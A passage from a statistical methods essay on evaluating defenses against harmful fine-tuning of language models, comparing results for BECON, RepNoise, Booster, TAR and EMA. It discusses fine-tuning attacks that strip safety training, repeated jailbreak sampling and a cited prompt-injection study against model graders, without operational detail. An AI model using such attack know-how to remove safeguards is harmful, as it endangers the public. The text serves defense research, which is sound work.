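Budgeting by hours instead of trials leads to a different allocation. Nguyen and colleagues measured 5.7 hours to train BECON on Llama-2-7B and 2.6 hours to train RepNoise. Thirty BECON trials would take 171 hours before any attack, enough time for 65 RepNoise trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any single rule makes a comparison fair, partly because years of experience, which can't be counted as trials, have already narrowed the sensible ranges for familiar methods.

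### Tuning the model with no defense

Ordinary fine-tuning may be the least tuned method in a comparison, because it is included to show the damage that defenses are meant to prevent. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the Dolly and Alpaca instruction datasets while varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (how many batches are combined before each update).

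The paper compared the best ordinary run with two defenses. One mixes safety examples into the training data. The other, the paper's own method EMA, keeps a running average of the weights so that the model cannot move abruptly away from its original, safer state. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

| Training data | Ordinary settings | Tuned ordinary settings | Added safety examples | EMA |
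|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96 | 4.62 | 4.81 | 2.70 |
| Alpaca | 18.46 | 8.08 | 9.81 | 3.08 |

Tuning alone does slightly better than adding safety examples on both datasets. It closes 86% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and EMA on Dolly and 67% on Alpaca. If a paper compared EMA only with the untuned run, readers would attribute a 13-point reduction on Dolly to EMA, even though tuning without any defense achieves 11 of those points.

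Tuning had mixed effects on the model's general usefulness. Its rating on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 when it was trained on Dolly but fell from 4.98 to 4.67 when it was trained on Alpaca. For three models trained on Dolly, tuning also lowered the score on harmless prompts from another benchmark by 5 to 9 points, while EMA lowered it by 4 at most. Some of the safety gained from tuning may therefore come from making the model less helpful in general.

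The remaining gap was larger on other models. On one set of harmful prompts, tuning lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter Phi model from 49.0 to 18.3, and the EMA defense lowered it to 1.5. For a Qwen model of the same size, tuning lowered the score from 63.5 to 13.3, and EMA lowered it to 3.1. But on prompts written to trick the Qwen model into complying, EMA did worse than the tuned baseline, scoring 70.6 against 66.7.

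EMA also received some tuning. Its main setting, η, controls how much of the earlier weights the average keeps, and the score on Dolly ranged from 10.19 to zero across the three values tested. Kim and colleagues state that they fixed η at 0.1, but their comparison of values lists the headline score of 2.70 under 0.25, the value they call the best trade-off. They also don't say which prompts they used to pick the best ordinary run. If they used the test prompts, the tuned baseline looks a little better than it should, and EMA may have had the same advantage.

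Kim and colleagues' results may settle a disagreement about training length. Fraser and colleagues cite one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs and another in which it tended to rise. Kim and colleagues found that the number of epochs made little difference at a high learning rate, because the model lost its safety training early and never recovered it. At a lower rate, longer training lowered the score from 15.6 to 8.6 with similar usefulness. Two research groups could reach opposite conclusions about epochs because they chose different learning rates.

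Batch size might make some undefended baselines look worse than necessary. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 Dolly examples selected because they tend to weaken safety, and found the most harm at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Nguyen and colleagues used a batch size of 16 for most models and 10 for the largest. The two studies used different data and training methods, so this is only a reason to try other batch sizes.

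None of this shows that good settings can replace a defense when someone puts harmful examples in the data. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing that with ten examples that train the model to be absolutely obedient but contain nothing harmful. The share of unsafe responses was 45.8% with ordinary settings and zero with tuned ones. The results in the BECON paper are consistent with a defense mattering more when the data contains harmful examples. BECON lowered the harmful score by only 0.2 points when the arithmetic data was all harmless, but by about 20 points when 20% of it was harmful.

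Part of that 20-point gap might still close with less fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 20 epochs, but a provider could try fewer, as long as customers still got the accuracy they wanted. That comparison would be fair for a fine-tuning service, where the provider chooses those settings, but not for open weights, where the attacker chooses them and has no reason to train less.

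### Is needing little tuning a merit?

It can be reasonable to run every rival at its defaults. Few users will run 30 trials, so a method that works straight away is more useful to them than one that works only after a search. Designers of defenses advertise this quality. *AsFT* (2025) penalises weight changes in directions likely to weaken safety. According to the paper, the method needs no meticulous tuning because any penalty weight between 0.1 and 10 works well. It also kept harmful scores low over a wider range of fine-tuning learning rates than two defenses that rely on extra safety data.

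Needing little tuning is a real merit in a defense, and it matters most for open-weight models. Their developers have to choose a defense's settings before they know the attack, and Hossain and colleagues found that settings tuned against a weak attack gave little protection from a strong one. Fine-tuning services can search for good settings more easily, because a provider knows its own training settings and can reuse one defended checkpoint for every customer. At the speeds that Huang and colleagues reported, 30 Booster trials with one attack each would take about 59 hours.

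But running rival defenses at their defaults measures ease of use only if the authors treat their own method the same way, by fixing its settings on one model and testing it on another without further changes. If they tune their method on the test model and leave the rivals at their defaults, the results reflect tuning effort as well as the quality of the defenses. The wide range reported for AsFT doesn't fully solve this, since its designers measured it in their own experiments and a new model might need a value outside it.

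Insensitivity is also of little use by itself, because a penalty that has no effect on the model gives the same harmful score at every strength. The expected-best curve does not favour such a penalty, because it shows both the score an untuned user would get, at one trial, and how much a search would improve it. In the invented example, the steady defense is the better choice for a small developer with time for one trial, and the sensitive one is better for a fine-tuning service that can run five.

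## What reporting the best or worst of many runs does to a score

When researchers try thirty configurations of a defense and report the lowest harmful score, the winning configuration would usually score higher if they ran it again. It is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also had a lucky seed, and choosing the lowest score selects for both. The same selection bias tends to inflate the score when researchers search for the most damaging attack and report the highest result.

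### How large the bias is

Suppose every configuration is equally good, so scores differ only by chance and follow a bell curve. This table shows the average score researchers would report if the true score were 20 and the standard deviation between runs were 5 points.

| Runs | Distance of the best run from the mean, in standard deviations | Reported harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 |
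| 5 | 1.16 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 9.2 |

With 40 runs, the reported score is less than half the true one, although the search has found nothing better.

Configurations differ in their true scores, so part of the improvement is real. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ and chance adds a standard deviation of σ, luck accounts for σ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average. With τ and σ both at 5 points, the best of ten configurations would score about 9.1 on average, but its true score would be about 14.6, so tuning and luck would each account for about 5.4 points of its improvement over the average of 20.

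To remove the bias, the researchers train the winning configuration again with a new seed, attack it, and report only the new score, which will average 14.6. Averaging the old score with the new one would keep half of the bias. The researchers should also use new harmful prompts, because the winner may have suited the old ones by chance.

This gives a rough check on the tuning results from TamperBench, where Hossain and colleagues picked the best of 30 configurations. If all 30 were equally good, the best score would still fall about 2.04 standard deviations below the mean by chance. Luck alone could explain Booster's drop of 0.15 on Llama-3-8B if the standard deviation between runs were about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is plausible for an unstable defense. The drop of 0.49 on Qwen3-8B would need a standard deviation of 0.24, so most of that drop is probably not due to luck.

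A developer might, though, train ten checkpoints with the same settings, attack them all and publish the one that held up best. Users get that exact checkpoint, so they keep the benefit of any luck in its training. A fair score for it requires new attacks and new prompts. Retraining is necessary only for a claim about the method, because other people who use the method will get different checkpoints.

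### Attackers who try more than once

An attacker can also run the same attack several times and keep the most harmful model. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack run independently has a 20% chance of breaking a defense, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. Two papers could therefore correctly report very different results for the same defense if one reports a single run and the other reports the best of ten.

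*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in published work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The score for the new method came from judging the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the score for the older method came from judging a single answer. A model that complies with a request only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries.

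Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on this model, though with a different judge.

They leave out fine-tuning attacks, which need a different setup, but the formula applies to any repeated attempt with a constant chance of success. In fine-tuning, that chance may depend on the checkpoint. Suppose one defended checkpoint in five always breaks and the other four never do. An attacker with one published checkpoint succeeds 20% of the time, even after ten attempts. If each attack instead has a 20% chance of breaking any checkpoint, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Attacking many checkpoints once each gives a 20% success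 rate in both cases, so researchers have to attack the same checkpoint repeatedly to distinguish the two cases.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Five failures in a row would happen 5% of the time if each attack had a 45% chance of success. Even ten in a row would happen about 5% of the time if that chance were 26%.

The number of trials in a search over attack settings also matters, and it is easy to change. The TamperBench experiments used 40 trials for most attacks, while the toolkit's usage example uses 50. If all settings were equally strong, going from 40 trials to 50 would raise the expected maximum by only 0.09 standard deviations, while going from 5 to 40 would raise it by one standard deviation.

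Part of a high maximum score is a real gain for the attacker, who keeps the model that produced it. The effect of a lucky data order during the attack stays in that model's weights. Luck with the test prompts or the judge does not help the attacker, and researchers can remove it by scoring the same attacked model again on new prompts.

### Three quantities that can rank defenses differently

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate mismatched estimands with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both numbers more precise but not make the comparison fair.

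For a defense under repeated attack, there are at least three reasonable estimands:

- the mean harmful score over runs
- the expected worst score in a fixed number of runs, k
- the chance that at least one of k runs passes a harm threshold

The average score and the worst score can rank two defenses differently. For example, if higher scores are worse, a leaky defense might score 30 after every attack, while a brittle one scores 10 after four attacks in five and 60 after the fifth. The brittle defense has the better average, 20 compared with 30, but its worst score is 60 compared with 30 for the leaky one.

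| Measure | Leaky defense | Brittle defense | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harmful score | 30 | 20 | Brittle |
| Expected worst of five runs | 30 | 43.6 | Leaky |
| Chance that any of five runs scores above 25 | 100% | 67% | Brittle |
| Chance that any of five runs scores above 50 | 0% | 67% | Leaky |

The expected worst score also depends on k. The brittle defense is still ahead with two runs, at 28, but falls behind with three, at 34.4. More data cannot resolve these disagreements, because the table already uses the true values.

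In real results, ranking defenses by mean score can also give a different order from ranking them by worst score. At the raised learning rate in the BECON paper, RepNoise has a slightly lower mean than BECON over three seeds, but RepNoise's worst score is 11.9 points higher.

When customers of a fine-tuning service make a model harmful by accident, the mean is usually the right score to report. Each customer trains a model for an ordinary purpose, and the mean is the share of harmful answers across all their models, if the models get similar requests. A customer may train several times, but will keep the most accurate model and has no reason to prefer the most harmful one. The mean doesn't show how the harm is distributed, though. With the brittle defense, 200 out of 1,000 customers would get a model that answers most harmful requests. A provider who cares about this distribution should also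 report the chance that a single run's harmfulness exceeds a threshold.

Deliberate attackers choose the most harmful model, so the worst of k runs is a better measure of the risk they pose, with k set to the number of runs they can carry out. The threshold measure is better still when harm depends on reaching a certain level of ability, as with hazardous biology. A model that recovers a little of that knowledge in every run may be less dangerous than one that recovers nearly all of it in a single run.

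### Averaging over 28 similar attacks

The average in the first version of the TAR paper covered 28 similar attacks. Qi and colleagues count 20 biosecurity attacks that used the same biology dataset, while the other eight used three other datasets. Many of the 28 attacks are likely to succeed or fail together, so the average covers fewer than 28 independent tests.

They recommend accounting for such clusters when averaging, and emphasizing the worst case more when security is at stake. For example, the two LoRA attacks that got past TAR made up only a fourteenth of the mean.

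Correcting for clusters is hard because someone has to decide what a cluster is. In their 2025 revision, Tamirisa and colleagues list 26 biosecurity attacks. Twenty of them, including the only two that use LoRA, are on one dataset, and two are on each of three others. Giving each dataset equal weight would cut the LoRA attacks' share of the average from 7.7% to 2.5%, while giving equal weight to LoRA and full fine-tuning would raise it to 50%. The worst case does not depend on these weights, and adding mild attacks to the list cannot hide a failure.

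The revision still reports an average in its main table. After the attacks, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions averages 35.2% with TAR, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. That average could come from 26 attacks that each recovered a little knowledge, or from about six that recovered everything and twenty that recovered nothing. The paper also charts every attack, and Tamirisa and colleagues describe accuracy as near chance for nearly all of them, with weaknesses to LoRA and some learning rates, so the second explanation is closer to the truth.

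Each result in that chart is a mean over three seeds. If an attack left accuracy at 25% with two seeds and raised it to 65% with the third, the chart would show 38%. That looks like a partial success for the defense, but an attacker would keep the third model, which has 65% accuracy.

The revision also shortened the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results after 1,000 training steps varied with the data order. They found that the defense held more consistently for 500 steps, and used 500 as the default in their updated results. Narrowing a claim to match the evidence is good practice, but they chose 500 steps after seeing where the defense held, so an independent test at that length would be stronger evidence than the results that led to the choice.

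Test attacks can also influence the defense itself. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined training on harmless data with training on hazardous data. Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of such an attack to TAR's training, and average accuracy after the two full-length versions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The change also helped against other attacks. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, so accuracy after the other 24 fell by about 8 points on average.

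### Rerunning only the losses

Choosing which results to check can introduce selection bias, even if researchers discard none of them. Nguyen and colleagues reran BECON and RepNoise only at settings where BECON had lost. The new seeds could correct losses caused by bad luck, but not any wins BECON owed to good luck, because those settings were not rerun.

Suppose researchers compare their defense with an equally good one, so each wins half of all single-seed comparisons. If they accept every win but rerun every loss with two more seeds and average all three results, they will report a win 65% of the time, assuming normally distributed noise. The bias in the BECON paper should be smaller, because its researchers reran only two of the four settings where RepNoise had won.

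Selection worked against BECON at the two settings that were rerun. These settings were chosen because RepNoise had done unusually well on them with the first seed, and the published means still include that seed. With only the two new seeds, BECON leads by 16.0 points in the 20-epoch attack and by 11.2 points at the raised learning rate. The published means show a smaller lead in the first case and almost a tie in the second. The reruns are therefore stronger evidence for BECON at these settings than the published means suggest, while the comparison as a whole still favours BECON.

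BECON beat RepNoise at seven of the eleven settings, but these wins are unchecked. Three came under mild attacks, where BECON scored between 1.0 and 3.4 and RepNoise scored at least 10. These three would probably survive more seeds, since RepNoise's score would have to drop almost to zero to reverse them. The other four are much less certain, because they were by 1.6 to 6.6 points under attacks that had largely defeated both defenses.

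A neutral rule, such as rerunning the closest results, would have picked different settings. BECON won three of the four closest comparisons between the two defenses and lost one, and the researchers reran none of them. However, they explain in the appendix why they picked the two settings they did rerun, and they give the score for every seed, so readers can work out the effect.

### Does one successful attack make averages irrelevant?

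In security, a single working attack is often enough to reject a defense. On this view, averaging over runs makes little sense, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

If developers make the absolute claim that no fine-tuning attack of up to 500 steps can remove a safeguard, one confirmed success within that limit proves them wrong, however many other attacks failed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of attacks an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism because it isn't meant to measure a rate. Since the success has to fall within the stated limits, Qi and colleagues kept most of their attacks within what the original papers claimed their defenses could withstand.

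An existence proof does not show which of two breakable defenses is better. Suppose one fails in half of all attack runs and the other in one run out of twenty. Both have failed at least once, so an existence proof cannot distinguish them. But ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of breaking the first and a 40% chance of breaking the second, and an attacker needs 2 attempts on average for the first and 20 for the second.

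Whether that difference matters depends on the price of an attempt. Rosati and colleagues estimated that one of their larger attacks on RepNoise cost 1.40 Canadian dollars. At that price, 20 attempts would cost 28 dollars, which would deter hardly anyone. If each attempt cost thousands of dollars, the same difference could make the attack unaffordable for many people.

It also depends on whether attackers can share their results. Each attacker on a fine-tuning service has to break a separate copy of the model, and the provider may notice repeated attempts. With open weights, one person can break the model and publish the result. If 100 people each try once, a defense that fails in 5% of runs has a 99.4% chance of breaking at least once. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance makes attacks harder at first but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that nobody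 can withdraw a model once it is public. For open-weight models, a lower failure rate therefore mostly delays a successful attack.

Even that benefit can disappear when someone finds a better attack. An attacker using TAR's original attack settings might have needed several attempts, but one using the gentler training schedule from Qi and colleagues can expect to succeed on the first try.

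## Testing whether two defenses differ

After a 20-epoch attack, Nguyen and colleagues measured a harmful score of 24.32 for Booster and 27.47 for BECON. Evaluating the two attacked models on a new set of harmful prompts would test whether that order holds for these two checkpoints. Someone choosing a defense would rather compare the methods themselves, and know whether Booster would still do better if both defenses were trained again.

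Comparing two checkpoints requires a different test from comparing two methods. When researchers compare checkpoints, the weights stay fixed and only the prompts vary, so 699 prompts give 699 observations. When they compare methods, the weights also vary between training runs. All 699 answers from a run come from the same set of weights, so each run adds only one observation, however many prompts the researchers use.

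### Comparing two checkpoints

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If a share p of the answers to n prompts is harmful, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Booster gave 170 harmful answers to 699 prompts and BECON gave 192, so the standard errors of their harmful-answer rates are 1.62 and 1.69 percentage points. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.62² + 1.69²), or 2.34 points. The rates differ by 3.15 points, which is only 1.34 times that standard error.

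Researchers usually turn this ratio into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in either direction if there were no true difference. The p-value here is 0.18, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated studies, runs from 1.4 points in BECON's favour to 7.7 points in Booster's favour.

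But both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model often gets one from the other. McNemar's test uses this overlap by looking only at the prompts where the models disagree. If b is the number of prompts where only BECON's answer was harmful and c is the number where only Booster's was, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here b − c is 22, the difference between the two totals. The result also depends heavily on b + c, which is unknown because Nguyen and colleagues report only totals.

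| Prompts where the models disagree | Only BECON harmful | Only Booster harmful | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 19 | 2.84 | 0.005 |
| 120 | 71 | 49 | 2.01 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 111 | 89 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 268 | 145 | 123 | 1.34 | 0.18 |

The last row is about what we would expect if the models' answers were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired test. The same 3.15-point gap is statistically significant if the models disagree on fewer than about 126 prompts. Publishing one harmful-or-safe label per prompt would therefore let readers run a more sensitive test without new experiments. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such paired comparisons and notes that every routine in it is decades old.

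Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. To detect a true difference of 3.15 points 80% of the time, researchers would need about 3,000 prompts without pairing and about 1,350 with it, if the models disagreed on the same share of prompts as in the second row. Miller works through a more favourable case, with smoothly graded scores and a 3-point difference, and gets 969 questions. (The variances and correlation in that example actually give about 727, because the variance of the difference should be 1/12 instead of 1/9.)

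If the models sample their answers at random, some of the disagreement is noise. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. In another of Miller's examples, going from one answer per question to ten nearly halves the smallest difference that 198 questions can detect. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variance between questions.

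Related prompts cause the opposite problem, a standard error that is too small. Five paraphrases of one request contain less information than five separate requests, but a simple formula counts them as five. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related prompts as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

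### When there are only ten prompts

The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested intervals based on this theorem in simulated evaluations where the true answer was known. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true answer 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow.

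The simple formula fails when every answer is the same. Before the attack, all three defended models in the VaccineBooster study refused all ten prompts. The formula gives a standard error of zero, as if ten refusals proved that the model always refuses. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72% to 100%.

After the attack, the Booster model refused five of the ten prompts and the VaccineBooster model refused two. Akram and colleagues compared them with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't assume normally distributed data. If the seven refusals had fallen at random among the 20 answers, Booster would have had at least five of them 17.5% of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, so p = 0.35.

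Fisher's test ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts, but a paired test would not find a significant difference either. Even if Booster refused both of the prompts that VaccineBooster refused, their results would differ on only three prompts, all in Booster's favour. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the exact p-value would be 0.25. Akram and colleagues estimate that they would need about forty prompts per model to reliably distinguish a 50% refusal rate from 20%, and several hundred to distinguish 50% from 40%.

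Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too cautious on small samples. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which treats every refusal rate as equally likely at first and then updates on the data. For five refusals against two, it gives a 91% probability that the Booster model has the higher refusal rate. That sounds more encouraging than the p = 0.35 from Fisher's test, although both use the same data.

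However, neither calculation accounts for retraining. If the comparison uses the model from the second VaccineBooster run, which refused four prompts, Fisher's test gives p = 1.00 and the Bayesian probability falls from 91% to 67%.

### Why more prompts cannot settle which method is better

A larger test set would not fix this, as the RepNoise and BECON reruns at the raised learning rate show. Each model in those reruns already answered about 700 prompts. This table shows the results of the unpaired prompt-level test for each seed separately.

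| Seed | RepNoise | BECON | Lower score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.63 | 34.33 | RepNoise | 11.7 |
| Second | 46.21 | 33.05 | BECON | 5.1 |
| Third | 42.20 | 32.90 | BECON | 3.6 |

All three results are highly significant, but they contradict each other about which method is better. Each is correct about the pair of models it compares. With the first seed, the RepNoise model is safer than the BECON model, and new prompts would almost certainly confirm this. With the second seed, the BECON model is safer.

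With 70,000 prompts, the gaps would be about ten times as large when measured in standard errors, but the contradiction would remain. The prompt-level standard error leaves out differences between training runs, so adding prompts can make it tiny without showing whether the two defenses differ.

### Testing the methods with Welch's test

To compare methods, researchers can reduce each run to a single harmful score and compare the two groups of scores. Welch's test suits defenses because it allows each method its own run-to-run variance. With means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs, it calculates

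t = (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Over three seeds of the 20-epoch attack, RepNoise has a mean of 32.33 and a standard deviation of 14.84, and BECON has a mean of 25.55 and a standard deviation of 1.66. The means differ by 6.78 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(73.4 + 0.9), or 8.6 points, so t is about 0.8.

How large t must be depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the data contain about the spread. Welch's formula for them is

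(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

The test has about 2 degrees of freedom here, because nearly all the variance comes from RepNoise and three runs give a poor estimate of its size. To be significant at the 5% level, t therefore has to exceed about 4.3 instead of 1.96. The p-value is about 0.5, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 30 points in RepNoise's favour to 43 in BECON's. The data are consistent with a large advantage for either defense, or with no difference.

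Unlike pairing by prompt, pairing the runs by seed does not help here, because two different training programs use their random numbers in different ways even when given the same seed. Pairing RepNoise's first seed with BECON's first seed, and so on, raises the standard error from 8.6 to 9.5 points. Pairing could help if the runs shared, for example, the same harmful examples in the same order during the attack.

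Each run in the test should be a newly trained checkpoint with its own attack. If researchers attack each checkpoint several times, they should enter only its average score, because attacks on the same checkpoint are not independent runs of the method.

### A permutation test makes fewer assumptions

Welch's test assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this assumption fits the ordinary machine learning tasks they studied. It doesn't fit the all-or-nothing scores in the RepNoise paper.

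A permutation test avoids the assumption. If the method made no difference, all 20 ways of labeling three of the six scores "RepNoise" and the other three "BECON" would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these labelings in which the two means differ by at least as much as the observed means do. For the 20-epoch attack, this happens in 8 of the 20 labelings, so p = 0.40.

The smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of runs. Even if every BECON run had beaten every RepNoise run, two of the 20 arrangements would be that extreme (the real one and the one with the defense labels swapped), giving a p-value of 0.10.

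| Runs per method | Arrangements | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three seeds per method, the number behind many published averages, this test therefore can't give a p-value below 0.05, whatever the scores are. Welch's test can, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which three seeds are too few to check. I think five seeds per method is a reasonable minimum for this reason alone.

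The permutation test's null hypothesis is that both sets of scores come from the same distribution, so a difference in spread can affect the result even when the means are equal. RepNoise and BECON clearly differ in spread, which makes a small p-value harder to interpret for this pair than for two defenses with similar spread.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The required number of runs follows from two conditions. To keep false positives at 5%, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With n runs per method, the squared standard error is (σ₁² + σ₂²)/n. Setting the true difference d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

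n ≈ 7.84 · (σ₁² + σ₂²)/d²

Miller uses the same reasoning to calculate how many questions an evaluation needs. The first row of the next table uses the measured values for RepNoise and BECON, and the other rows use invented standard deviations typical of stable defenses.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviations | Runs per method by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6.78 | 14.84 and 1.66 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 1 | 44 |
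| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.4 |

BECON and Booster differ by 0.6 points on two of the tasks with Qwen2-7B. Although both methods are stable, telling them apart would take more runs than the noisy RepNoise comparison. Large gaps between stable methods need very few runs. The formula treats the standard deviations as known, so the number of runs it gives is too low when that number is below about five, but three to five runs of each method would be plenty for the RepNoise comparison and for large gaps between stable methods.

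The figure of 38 is very rough. If RepNoise's true standard deviation were 8 points, 12 runs of each method would be enough, and if it were 25, researchers would need 107. It is also better to set d before the experiment, as the smallest difference that would change someone's decision, than to use a difference estimated from the same data. Halving d quadruples the number of runs needed.

Training both methods the same number of times wastes compute when one is much noisier. At the speeds Nguyen and colleagues report, training RepNoise and BECON 38 times each would take 315 hours. Because nearly all the uncertainty comes from RepNoise, 42 RepNoise runs and 5 BECON runs would give the same precision in 138 hours.

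### The hierarchical bootstrap

Welch's test compresses each run into one number and discards the individual answers. A hierarchical bootstrap keeps every level of the experiment. It imitates repeating the whole study by drawing from the existing results with replacement, so that some results appear several times and others not at all. For two defenses with several checkpoints each, several attacks per checkpoint and one label per answer, it works like this:

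1. For each defense, draw as many checkpoints as there were originally, with replacement.
2. For each drawn checkpoint, draw from its attack runs in the same way.
3. Draw a new set of prompts with replacement, and use that set for both defenses.
4. Calculate both harmful scores from the drawn labels and record the difference.
5. Repeat all this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

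Using the same prompts for both defenses in step 3 preserves the pairing, so a hard set of prompts raises both scores and its effect partly cancels out in the difference. The order of the levels also matters, because drawing individual answers from a single pool would treat a thousand answers from one unlucky checkpoint as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, studied whether a language model that grades answers is harder to fool when untrusted text is presented as the output of a software tool. For each prompt layout, they ran 18 automated searches for an attack and tested the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. Their two-level bootstrap resampled searches first and then questions.

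With GPT-5.4 grading school arithmetic, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with a plain prompt and 60% with the tool layout. The difference was 31.6 points (interval 13.1 to 49.9). Treating the 1,080 answers per layout as independent would have given an interval of about ±4 points instead of ±18. The interval is wide because some searches found a very effective attack and others found nothing.

Gros and Gleave kept the number of searches by each of their three attacker models fixed, so their intervals cover new searches by those three models but not searches by other models. Similarly, if a comparison of defenses draws only from runs at one learning rate, its interval doesn't cover results at other learning rates.

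The bootstrap also can't account for variation that the experiment didn't sample. With one checkpoint per defense, step 1 draws the same checkpoint every time, so the interval omits the variance from defense training without any warning. Three checkpoints are better but still too few. The bootstrap on the three run scores for each defense after the 20-epoch attack gives an interval of about −10 to 19 points for RepNoise's score minus BECON's, less than half as wide as Welch's −30 to 43. The interval is narrower because of the same weakness that Bowyer and colleagues found with small sets of questions, not because the estimate is more precise.

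Researchers can check such an analysis by running it where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. To do the same for a defense, researchers could train ten checkpoints with identical settings, split them at random into two groups of five, and compare the groups as if they were different methods. If the analysis often shows a significant difference, its intervals are too narrow.

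### How often one method beats the other

With enough runs, even a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose a criterion based on the probability that method A does better than method B when each runs once. They estimate this probability as the share of paired runs in which A does better, and compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping.

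They would call A better only if the result is both significant and meaningful. It is significant if the whole interval lies above 0.5, the value for two evenly matched methods, and meaningful if the interval's upper end exceeds a threshold γ, which they set at 0.75. The second condition is lenient, since it requires only that the data be consistent with a 75% chance of winning.

If two methods' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a 75% chance that a run of one outscores a run of the other corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations between their means. Detecting a gap that large takes about 17 runs of each method, by the sample-size formula.

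Bouthillier and colleagues compared their criterion with common practice in simulations based on their five tasks.

| How researchers decide | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing averages did badly because the threshold was set to the typical size of published improvements, about two standard deviations, which ignores how precise an average of 50 runs is. A test such as Welch's adjusts the threshold to the variance and the number of runs, which avoids most of the problem.

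At both rerun attack settings, BECON beats RepNoise with two of the three seeds, so its estimated probability of winning is 0.67. But with only three pairs, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 1, so BECON fails the significance check.

The criterion also ignores the size of each win, a serious drawback for safety. The brittle defense from the previous section, which usually scores 10 but sometimes 60, beats the leaky one's steady 30 with a probability of 0.8. With enough runs, it would pass the criterion, although its failures are far worse. The probability of winning suits someone who will train a model once and wants the better odds, but it should appear next to the scores.

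### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A large p-value can mean that two defenses are nearly equal or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. With three runs each, Welch's test would detect a true difference of 6.78 points between RepNoise and BECON only about 8% of the time, assuming the standard deviations measured after the 20-epoch attack.

The raised learning rate is an even clearer example. The two means differ by 0.75 points, with a p-value of about 0.95, but the standard error is 11.6 points and the 95% interval extends roughly 50 points in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues call the methods comparable at this setting, but an interval this wide is also consistent with a large difference.

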